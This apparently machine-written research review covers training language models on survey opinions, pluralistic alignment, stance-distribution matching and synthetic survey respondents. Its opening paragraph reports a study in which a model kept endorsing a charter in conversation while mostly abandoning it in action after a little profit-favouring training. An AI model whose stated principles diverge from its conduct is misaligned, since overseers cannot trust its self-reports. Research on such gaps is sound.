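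A model can also keep endorsing a principle while no longer acting on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, 164 of the training decisions (2%) favoured profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Both versions still endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation. Far more than 2% of survey answers from a divided public conflict with any one principle, so a model that first read a general explanation might not keep following it after training on those answers. Whether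 a separate reason for each answer would work better is untested.

### An experiment on survey opinions

Nobody seems to have trained copies of a model on survey opinions, some with written reasons and some without, and then scored their essays. The political Pew questions that Dierking and colleagues used, 345 of them for training, would suit this experiment. Every copy would train on both orders of the answer options.

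| Training text | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Label only | The usual method |
| Label, then reason | Practice in defending a choice already made |
| Reason, then label | Practice in taking a side in prose |
| Neutral sentences, then label | The effect of any extra text |
| Reason, then label, with the side chosen at random for each question | Practice in arguing, without a consistent opinion |

The first four methods each need a liberal copy and a conservative copy, and the random-side control needs one copy, for a total of nine. Training each one three times would give 27. The neutral sentences should be as long as the reasons.

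People should write the reasons, perhaps five for each answer so that the model sees more than one argument. This requires 3,450 short texts (345 × 2 × 5), because the *PrimeX* explanations cover only nine questions. Repeating the two reason methods with model-written text would add four copies per run and show how much the writing model's own arguments carry over into the essays. Grouping the arguments in the essays, as Wright and colleagues did, would show which ones appear only after training on model-written reasons.

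Each copy would then choose an answer to each held-out question and, in a separate conversation, write an essay on it without seeing the options. Because the copies trained on reasons would already have practiced short arguments, their results would test whether that practice changes long essays on other questions, not whether training on choices alone carries over to essays.

The outcome is the gap between the liberal and conservative copies' average essay ratings on the seven-point scale. Training with reasons would count as a success if it produced a gap at least half a point wider than both label-only training and training with neutral sentences, and if the copies were no worse at choosing their group's answers. Half a point is about the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect. If the gap were wider than with label-only training but not wider than with neutral sentences,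 the content of the reasons would have added nothing measurable.

If the random-side copy's essays move further from the middle of the scale in both directions, training on reasons has made the model more likely to argue for a side, whatever its opinion. The tester can also start a copy's reply with the letter for the opposite side and let it continue. If a liberal copy then defends the conservative answer as strongly as its own, it has learned to justify whichever letter it is given. I expect this to happen more often after label-first training.

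## What should an essay say after training on a group's spread of opinions?

A model trained to match a divided public can spread its probability over four answer letters, but an essay has to say something in particular. On Pew's question about education spending, the shares were 54% for "A top priority", 34% and 8% for the two middle answers, and 4% for "Should not be done". These shares don't determine what an essay should say.

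Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree. Each suggests a different kind of essay, and siding with the majority is a further option:

- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each response as often as the people it represents would. Over many requests, 54% of its essays would call education spending a top priority and 4% would oppose it.
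- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, so a single essay would cover them all. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whichever perspective the request names, so its essay would take a view only when told whose.
- A majority model always argues that education spending is a top priority. Training can produce one by accident, since most of the methods that Liu, Xu and colleagues tried amplified the majority in their data.

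Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. It is unclear whether the 4% view qualifies. They suggest polling people on which answers are reasonable and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 5%, the essay would cover three views and omit outright opposition.

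### A hundred essays on education spending

Suppose four models each write 100 essays on federal education spending, with no perspective in the prompt, and a judge who makes no mistakes records which option each essay supports. Each model then writes another 100 essays, 25 for each option, with an instruction to argue for that option. Only the steerable model follows the instruction. Steerable pluralism doesn't specify what that model should do when the prompt gives no perspective, so in this example it covers all four views in the first 100 essays.

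| Model | Essays for each option, in order | Distance from the public's shares | Views covered by one essay | Essays that argue for the requested option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the public | 54, 34, 8, 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 25 of 100 |
| Majority | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.46 | 1 of 4 | 25 of 100 |
| Balanced | None take a side | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 100 |
| Steerable | None take a side | 1 | 4 of 4 | 100 of 100 |

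The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the essays' shares and the public's. For the majority model it is (0.46 + 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.46. For the balanced model it is 1, the largest possible, because all its essays fall into a category that no respondent chose. Real samples would vary by chance. A sample of 100 essays from a perfectly matched model would typically be about 0.06 from the public's shares, and about 2% of such samples would contain no essay opposing the spending.

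How bad the majority model looks depends on the measure. On total variation distance, it does worse than a model that picks a view at random with equal chances (0.46 against 0.38). On Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account, it does better than the random model (0.21 against 0.29), because most people who disagree with the majority chose the neighbouring option. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, because it gives no probability to views that 46% of people hold.

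The majority model has an even larger advantage when models are judged by accuracy. If the tester draws one respondent at random and checks whether the essay takes that person's view, the majority model is right 54% of the time and the matched model 42% (0.54² + 0.34² + 0.08² + 0.04²). If the target is the group's most popular answer, as it was for Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, the majority model scores 100%. A trainer who picks a model by accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that never writes essays taking the views of the other 46% of respondents.

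The most popular answer also depends on how the pollster divides the options. Suppose Pew had split "A top priority" into "the top priority" and "one of several top priorities", and the people who chose it had divided evenly between the two. Each would have 27%, so "important, but not a top priority" would lead with 34%. A model trained on the most popular answer would then argue for that position, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

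For essays that cover several views, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates coverage, the share of people's views that the model expresses, from validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. The majority essay has 25% coverage and 100% validity. A balanced essay that added a fifth view held by nobody would have 100% coverage and 80% validity. Without the validity score, a model could improve by inventing views. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking separately for missing views, because a model can be close to the public overall and still omit one. A model whose essays split 54, 38, 8 and 0 is only 0.04 from the public, but it never expresses the view held by one person in 25.

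### Simulation, advice and ghost-writing

The matched model is the right one for a polling firm that wants to try out an open question before paying for interviews, because the firm needs essays that differ the way people's answers do. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes simulation as generating multiple, possibly divergent responses that together approximate the range of human perspectives. Few respondents answer a question about schools by reviewing four positions. A firm that read 100 balanced essays would conclude that nobody thought education a top priority, and if all 100 gave the majority view, it would conclude that everybody did.

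Steering can help with simulation if the firm names a group in each prompt, but the essays then have to match the spread of opinion within that group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how much closer the instruction brings the model to the group's real answers. Suppose 54% of a model's essays call education spending a top priority by default, and 10% do when the prompt asks for a Republican's view. The figure among Republicans was 36%, so the instruction moved the essays in the right direction but too far, widening the gap from 18 points to 26.

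The balanced essay, which is useless to the polling firm, looks like the best default for an assistant. If a user asked whether the federal government should spend more on schools, a matched model would argue that more spending is a top priority 54 times in 100 and oppose any increase 4 times in 100. She couldn't tell whether she had received a common view or a rare one, and she might read the opposite if she asked again. Sorensen and colleagues add that a matched model repeats common opinions often, even harmful ones, and that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

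The main objection to the balanced essay is false balance, since it may give a view held by 4% as much room as one held by 54%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models struggle with this. An essay that did so would give the user the whole distribution in one reply. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Meister and others, which found that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's distribution of opinion than when they reproduce it through sampled answers. But if the user wants to know whether smaller classes help children learn, a count of opinions is a poor answer, because support for a view isn't evidence that it is true.

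Chat training already pushes models toward the balanced essay. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) found that chat training makes responses longer, and that a single response then covers what several samples from the model before chat training would have said. So a chat model whose essays look the same after survey training, as Jo's did, may be doing what its developer wants.

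Using the majority view can make sense when a system has to pick one action, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining judgements into one can be useful then. But a user who asks for advice hasn't asked what most people would do, and on this question 46% of people disagree with the majority.

Ghost-writing calls for a steerable model. If the resident wants a letter urging her council to spend its grant on the school roof, the model should not weigh both sides or draw a stance at random from the group's opinions. Developers have to decide which perspectives users can request, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives invite stereotypes. A request may also name a person but no opinion, like the one for a letter from Ruth Keller, the retired bus driver. A spread of views would be realistic across letters from a thousand invented bus drivers, but if Ruth is real, the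 model should ask for her opinion.

### Training prose toward chosen shares

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which trains a model's prose toward a chosen spread of stances while rewarding the model for something else. The training uses free text, so it doesn't rely on a stance carrying over from answer letters.

The starting point is the usual RLHF objective:

maximize E[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

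Here r is the reward, π is the model's distribution over responses, and π₀ is the starting model's distribution. The solution, π_R, amplifies small reward gaps.

The next step sorts all possible responses by the perspective they express. Let p(s) be the total probability of responses that express perspective s, and let q(s) be the share that the developer wants. The new constraint is

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

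where ε is the tolerance. Dierking and colleagues show that the amount of the RLHF objective a model gives up is proportional to its divergence from π_R. That divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_R) = KL(p ‖ p_R) + Σ p(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_R(·|s))

The term KL(p ‖ p_R) measures changes in how often each perspective appears, and the sum measures changes in how the model expresses each one. The constraint applies only to how often perspectives appear. Changing how the model expresses them would cost reward and gain nothing, so the best solution leaves that alone:

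π*(y) = π_R(y) × p*(s) / p_R(s)

Suppose π_R writes pro-spending essays 97% of the time and the constraint lowers this to 54%. The probability of each pro-spending essay is then multiplied by 0.54/0.97, or about 0.56, so if one of them was three times as likely as another, it still is. The probability of every other essay is multiplied by 0.46/0.03, or about 15.

The shares themselves end up between those of π_R and the target:

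p*(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = β/(β + η)

where a smaller η means a heavier penalty for missing the target. Take two views with even starting odds, a target of 54 to 46, a β of 100 and an η of 1. With a reward gap of 0.1, the model ends at about 56 to 44 instead of the 22,000 to 1 that RLHF alone would produce. With a gap of 1, it ends at 76 to 24. A large enough gap can still leave the minority view with very little, but as long as η stays fixed, stronger reward training can't eliminate it.

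#### The judge in the loop

Training can't add up the probabilities of all possible essays, so Dierking and colleagues estimate the shares from samples. GPT-5.6-Luna does the judging:

1. The judge reads each question and rates from 0 to 3 how strongly it involves the value that has a target. Only questions rated 2 or 3 count toward the target.
2. The model writes eight answers to each of eight questions.
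3. The judge places each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 or marks it as malformed.
4. The trainer keeps a running tally, based on roughly the last 256 ratings.
5. Each answer earns a credit of log q(s) − log p(s), added to its ordinary reward. If the target share for a rating of 7 is 25% and only 5% of recent answers got a 7, another 7 earns 1.6. If half of them did, it earns −0.7. Malformed answers earn less than any usable answer can.
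6. Training makes the answers with above-average totals for their question more likely.

The tally pools all the relevant questions, so a model could favour deferring to leaders on every question about work, oppose it on every question about school, and still meet the target. Dierking and colleagues think a pooled target is more natural, because a separate target for each question would require the model to change its stance when someone repeats a request. That is a good argument for an assistant, but a simulator has to get each question right. A pooled target would allow it to support a policy that most people oppose, as long as it made up for this on other questions.

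They ran the method twice on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using open-ended versions of the CDEval questions about everyday decisions.

| | Competition rewarded | Enjoyment rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded side chosen in multiple choice, early in training and at the end | 43%, 97% | 82%, 91% |
| Value with a target spread | Deferring to leaders or questioning them | Personal choice or group loyalty |
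| Divergence of the prose ratings from the target, before and after | 0.58, 0.24 | 1.12, 0.67 |

The spread of opinions moved toward its target in both runs, while the reward had its usual effect on the other value. The spread improved less for personal choice, partly because many of those questions also involve enjoyment, which the reward was pushing in one direction.

Both targets were symmetrical curves that the researchers made up, and neither gave any weight to a rating of 4. When 24% of answers are rated 4, as they were at the start of the run on personal choice, another answer rated 4 gets a reward of about −5.5. The method as they ran it therefore trains the model not to give balanced answers, which suits a simulator better than an assistant. A developer could put weight on 4, but the scale doesn't distinguish an essay that covers every view from one that says very little.

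The same judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments with several viewpoints, found that language models overcount viewpoints and misread concessions. If an essay concedes that taxes are already high before calling for more school spending, the judge could count it toward the wrong side, and training would then reinforce the mistake. Dierking and colleagues say that a better-validated judge could replace theirs. They present the two runs as preliminary and don't claim that the method preserves a model's ability to follow instructions.

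### Who sets the shares

In stance-distribution matching, the developer supplies the target distribution. A poll would be easier to defend than an invented distribution, but the developer still has to choose whose answers to use, and the two parties' answers on education spending are far apart. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general assistant like ChatGPT and leave the question open.

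A model that matches the national figure may still be wrong about particular groups. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option, but the model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall share is correct at 50%, but it's off by 60 points for each group. When a group has only 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a model trained to match their answers closely would partly learn noise. Developers also have to choose how much weight to give each view. One who wants to reproduce public opinion would give the 4% view four essays in 100, while one who wants to protect minority views might give it more.

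Most requests raise questions that pollsters haven't asked. Pew's 54% concerns what the federal government should do for future generations, and nobody has polled the resident's town about its one-off grant. Using the shares from a related question is risky, since the parties disagreed about education spending but were almost equally worried about public schools. A survey-trained model could estimate the missing shares from its letter probabilities, and a trainer could then use them as the target for another model's prose, but the first model's errors would carry over.

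The shares also cover only the views the pollster listed, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that people can't choose an option they aren't offered. An essay might argue that the states should pay, or that teachers need the money more than buildings do, but we can't tell from the shares how often either argument should appear.

### Measuring the spread of free text

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specify both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare with. Some count more than once, so there are 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton entries use a general population, so the review found none that tests whether an essay covers the views within a particular country or subgroup. Much of the distributional work still evaluates only multiple-choice answer letters. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model write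 out perspectives from different demographic groups, but it scores the result from first-token probabilities.

Researchers have begun to measure how much of the range of views a model's prose covers. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, compared eight models' answers to 60 questions with the judgements of 1,208 people in a US-representative study. On a scale where 1 means full coverage, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. The paper also reports that an automated version of the test ranks answers much as people do, with a correlation of 0.88. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) adds that coverage in this study had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A neutral tone is therefore not a reliable sign that an essay covers the range of views.

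*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real people's comments into separate claims and counts how many a model's text includes. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, so a resident who mentions that she supports the school might get a narrower essay than a neighbour who doesn't state a view.

Training seems to help a model cover more views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. In one set of tests with five views to cover, the trained model's average score was 41.3, compared with 23.2 for the same model when it was only prompted to give several views. With ten views, the scores fell to 24.0 and 14.4, so covering longer lists remains hard.

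Researchers can also score the same texts for both coverage and frequency. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) groups reviews by the combination of points they make, then reports how many of the groups a model's reviews cover and how closely the model's share of reviews in each group matches people's. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that existing coverage scores don't show which topics a model leaves out, and instead tracks how prominent each topic is.

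Yang and colleagues measure coverage without sorting texts into categories. They convert texts into numbers that represent meaning and count a person's text as covered if at least one model text lies close to it. They tested five models on thinking up uses for common objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, the models covered 35%, 39% and 47% of the human texts in these tasks, respectively, while a second human sample of the same size covered about 89% in each. At least 94% of the models' texts fell within the range of what people wrote, and the human texts the models missed were mostly unusual ones at the edges of that range. Making the sampling more random raised coverage but also produced more texts outside the human range, and pooling several models' output didn't close the gap with the human sample.

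None of these tasks involves political opinion, but the method could show whether a model that takes each side exactly as often as the group does also gives the range of reasons that people give. A tester would collect essays from people on each side, split them in half, and check whether the model's essays cover the first half as well as the second half does.

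## Can fine-tuned models stand in for people on open-ended survey questions?

Researchers who want people's reasons as well as their choices ask open-ended questions, which respondents answer in their own words. The German Longitudinal Election Study asks its panel to name the most important problem facing Germany. Someone who answers "pensions" already had pensions in mind, whereas someone who ticks "pensions" on a list may only be agreeing that they matter. Respondents can also name a problem the researchers never thought of, and their wording can show how they understood the question.

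Ma, Cao and colleagues give the example of asking people how much they worry about climate change. One person worries that their children won't have clean air, and another worries about losing a job in the coal industry. Both might tick "A lot". A model could match the shares for "A lot", "A little" and "Not at all" and still attribute every worry to dirty air, because the training loss contains only the shares. An open-ended question also requires the model to supply the topics, whereas a forced-choice question only requires it to divide its probability among answers that somebody else wrote. The gains that Suh and colleagues found on new forced-choice questions therefore don't show how well their models would answer open-ended ones.

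### The case for simulating open answers

Of 53 simulation studies that Ma, Cao and colleagues checked, 11 included free text and only 4 relied mainly on it. They think this wastes what language models are good at. Answer options can steer a model as they steer people, and free text lets a researcher check whether a simulated person's reasons fit the profile in the prompt. They also expect simulated open-ended answers to bring up minority views that a list of options would leave out.

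That last benefit is the least certain, because a researcher who gets an unanticipated view from a model learns only that the view is possible, and still has to ask people whether anyone holds it. Ma, Cao and colleagues warn of a related danger, that plausible but unverifiable claims from a simulation could later be mistaken for public opinion. Their position paper has no experiments, and they point out that few surveys have collected the free-form answers needed to check a model's.

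### What synthetic answers would have to match

Many language researchers score generated text by its word overlap with a reference text. Dash, Karri and colleagues (2025), in *Polypersona*, fine-tuned small models on 3,568 survey answers written for invented personas and report overlap scores of this kind. Ma, Cao and colleagues consider such scores inadequate for simulation, and it's easy to see why. "Pensions" and "the retirement system" share no words, while a model that always gave the commonest answer could overlap with a lot of people. Four other comparisons matter more to a survey researcher:

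- **Topics.** When coders sort both sets of answers into topics, they find the same topics in the same shares.
- **Variety.** The synthetic answers differ from one another as much as people's answers do.
- **Traits.** A person's age, party or region is as closely linked to the content of the answer as it is among real respondents.
- **Conclusions.** An analyst who works only with the coded synthetic answers reaches the same findings.

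Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, measured the first three on the German question. They took three chat models with no survey training, gave them six traits of each real respondent, and asked for that person's answer in one sentence. A classifier sorted the answers into 16 topics. The table shows the results for November 2019. The distance is 0 when the topic shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Entropy is higher when answers are spread over more topics.

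| | Respondents | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from respondents' topic shares | | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Entropy of topics | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
| Average words per answer | 2.3 | 25.7 | 43.8 | 36.4 |
| Answers that mention Covid | 0% | 3% | 0.2% | 42% |

The prompt gave the date as November 2019, before Covid was a public issue, but Gemma still wrote about the pandemic in 42% of its answers.

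Llama 2's answers were at first nearly as varied as the respondents', but in the survey of April and May 2020, 92% of them concerned health policy, and their entropy was 0.58 against 2.02 for the respondents. The distance between the model's topic shares and the respondents' was almost the same as before, at 0.29, so a tester who looked only at distance would have missed the loss of variety. Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues conclude that the model represents the public less well when opinions are more diverse. Their correlation between diversity and distance, −0.35 over ten rounds of the survey, suggests the opposite, but ten rounds aren't strong evidence for either reading.

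They measured how strongly each trait was associated with the topic of an answer using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the trait determines the topic). Among respondents, V was 0.16 for party and 0.06 for region. When the prompt contained all six traits, Llama 2 came close on party (0.17) but exaggerated region (0.15). When the prompt contained only one trait, V rose to 0.42 for region and 0.35 for party. This could matter for survey fine-tuning because Suh and colleagues' prompts name one group at a time. Training on respondents' actual answer shares may correct the exaggeration in the answer letters, but it is unknown whether it would also correct it in prose.

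More recent models also follow their personas too closely. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real people in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. The two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same traits, while the real people's own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44. The study didn't test essays, but a model that relies too heavily on a few traits when it picks an answer will probably do the same when it writes one.

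Variety within an answer and variety across answers need separate measures. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) coded answers from people and language models to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers covered a median of four themes, and people's covered one. Yet the models' answers were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347. A single synthetic answer thus seems richer than a real one, but a set of them varies less. The proportions also differed, with 29.6% of people wanting their data deleted and only 11.1% of the models' answers asking for that.

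Language models can exaggerate or understate the differences between political parties. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and others in which GPT-3.5 inflated the hostility between American parties about sevenfold. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) found the reverse, a model that pulled every party toward an even split. Its error was 6.6 points for the public as a whole but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Still, if the direction of the error varies between models, researchers can't apply a standard correction. Coding open-ended answers would add further mistakes.

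### What AI means to a thousand Americans

NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, has tested whether synthetic answers could speed up the design of open-ended questions. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with those of 1,024 people who said what they wanted the government to work on. The models' answers differed considerably in length from people's, even when both were asked for "a few sentences".

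*LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* (Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, 2025) compared how about 1,000 members of NORC's panel and five models explained what AI meant to them. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all used without further training. The comparison covered the number of words, a readability score, and lexical diversity, which is the number of different words adjusted for the length of the answer. The models' answers were somewhat similar to people's in readability, but none of the five models gave answers similar in length or lexical diversity.

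They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 human answers. The trained model's answers moved closer to people's in length and lexical diversity, and their readability was also similar. In the examples on the slides, one answer from an untrained model is 75 words long, defines AI and ends with its potential to revolutionise various industries. The fine-tuned model's answers include "hype", "AI is the future!" and "Soulless software created by the devil himself".

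Those read like things people would type into a survey box, but all three measures concern the surface of the text. They would come out the same if the model had called AI the devil's work five times as often as the panel did. Huang and colleagues report that the trained model's answers reflect a variety of attitudes, but they support this with selected examples and give no topic shares or comparison by age, party or education. Of the four criteria, only variety has any evidence, and that evidence is about vocabulary. Training on a hundred answers seems to be enough to teach a model how people write in a survey, but probably not how often they hold each view.

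### Training on the shares of short answers

Jo trained directly on those shares, using short answers from *Family Feud*. The data set has 100 people's answers to each of 8,714 questions. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

Since one answer can take several tokens, Jo arranged the answers to each question as a tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people asked to name something that protects them from the sun answer "umbrella" 40% of the time, "sun hat" 35% and "sunglasses" 25%. If "um" and "sun" are tokens, the first branch has targets of 0.40 for "um" and 0.60 for "sun". After "um", the next token should always be "brella". After "sun", the targets are 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, for "hat" and 0.42 for "glasses". The loss adds up the cross-entropy at every branch:

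L = −Σ β P(token | tokens so far) log Q(token | tokens so far)

Jo tried weights β of 5, 10 and 20 on the first token, because an error there puts the rest of the answer on the wrong branch. Every other token has a weight of 1. As written, the loss gives every later branch the same weight, so the ending of an answer that two people gave counts as much as the ending of one that fifty gave. Weighting branches by the number of people wouldn't change the best possible model, but with equal weights a small model that can't fit everything may use some of its capacity on rare answers.

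Jo trained the same small Llama model on about 870 questions and tested it on about 7,000. For each test question, the model generated 100 short answers, and software grouped those with similar meanings and matched the groups to people's answers. After training, the average total variation distance between the model's and people's answer shares fell from 0.74 to 0.67 on the test questions, so two-thirds of the model's probability would still have to move to other answers to match people's answers. On the training questions, the distance was 0.60. The share of test questions on which the model produced no answer that any of the 100 people had given fell from about 30% to 20%.

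The test may underrate the model, since Jo limited its range by allowing only the six most likely tokens at each step. The matching rule was loose, though, so the 20% is striking. These questions are also easier than opinion questions because they have a handful of common answers and don't ask for reasons. The experiment can't test how respondents' traits relate to their words, since it has no information about who answered.

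Training also changed the model's other writing. The trained copy left jokes without punchlines and cut stories short, and it repeated stories about a girl in a village more often than the original did. But its jokes became more varied, because the original had mostly told one type. Evidently, variety on one kind of request does not reliably predict variety on another.

The tree would be hard to extend to longer answers. If 100 people each write two sentences about school funding, hardly any two answers will share more than their first few words. After that, every branch has a single continuation with a target of 100%, and the method becomes much the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on each person's text. Nothing in the loss then represents the share of people who mentioned teachers' pay. Jo names matching such shares as an open question. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution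 matching, which does use such shares, but so far only with invented targets.

### From closed training to open answers

Nobody seems to have trained a model on forced-choice survey answers and then compared its open-ended answers with real respondents' by these criteria. Jo compared the survey-trained copy's replies only with the original model's. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes work in the other direction, in which "Doppelgänger" models trained on one person's utterances write free-text survey answers that software then sorts into fixed categories. This sorting discards the reasons and wording that make open-ended questions worth asking.

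Indirect evidence suggests that imitating a person in writing is harder than picking that person's answer. In *TwinVoice* (2025), every model scored lower when it had to write as a given person than when it chose among options. The models did comparatively well on consistency of opinion and worse on the person's tone and memories. The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse a survey-trained model would do at writing than at choosing.

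### Drafting questions, testing them, replacing people

The best test of synthetic respondents as a survey design tool used forced-choice questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and 258 earlier answers of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and had it answer 22 questions planned for the next survey. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered, so the model couldn't have seen the results in training. The model's ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from the 1,161 residents who later answered. It also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88), but not which would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08).

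The distributions were wrong for 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. Fine-tuning on earlier waves mainly improved the ranking of questions by how much their answers vary, raising the correlation from 0.31 to 0.43 or 0.44. It did not improve the ranking by average answer. The model also overestimated how much residents know. It predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% of real residents knew nothing about it. On an open-ended question, that kind of error would leave out the people who write "no idea", whose answers are part of the result.

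Bafna and colleagues conclude that simulation can help a designer shortlist questions but does not replace the pilot or the data collection. Sarstedt and others, cited in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, reviewed 285 comparisons and likewise found synthetic samples most credible in the early stages of design. I think the same limit should apply to open-ended questions, but I am less confident because nobody has run an equivalent test on them.

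Within that limit, fine-tuned models have some practical uses. A designer could have one answer a draft question about the town's grant to check whether the wording invites answers about something else, or to make a first list of topics for the coders. NORC's fine-tuned model should be much better than an ordinary chat model for testing coding software, since software that can handle tidy 75-word definitions may fail on a one-word answer like "hype". These uses don't require the simulated shares to be accurate. A designer who wants to know what people misunderstand still has to ask people, because Bafna and colleagues tested only how well simulations rank questions, not whether they reveal misunderstandings.

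A model must meet all four criteria to replace respondents. Checking its answers to a new question requires collecting real ones, which makes the synthetic ones mostly unnecessary. Replacement would therefore save money only if success on past questions reliably predicted success on new ones. Suh and colleagues have provided some evidence of this for answer letters, but there is none for free text.

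The real answers are also getting harder to trust, because some respondents to online surveys now have a chatbot write their open-ended answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, and found that the model-written ones were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. A researcher who fine-tunes on recent panel data without screening it could therefore train a model on chatbot-written answers, then find that it matches the panel well because the panel contains such answers too.
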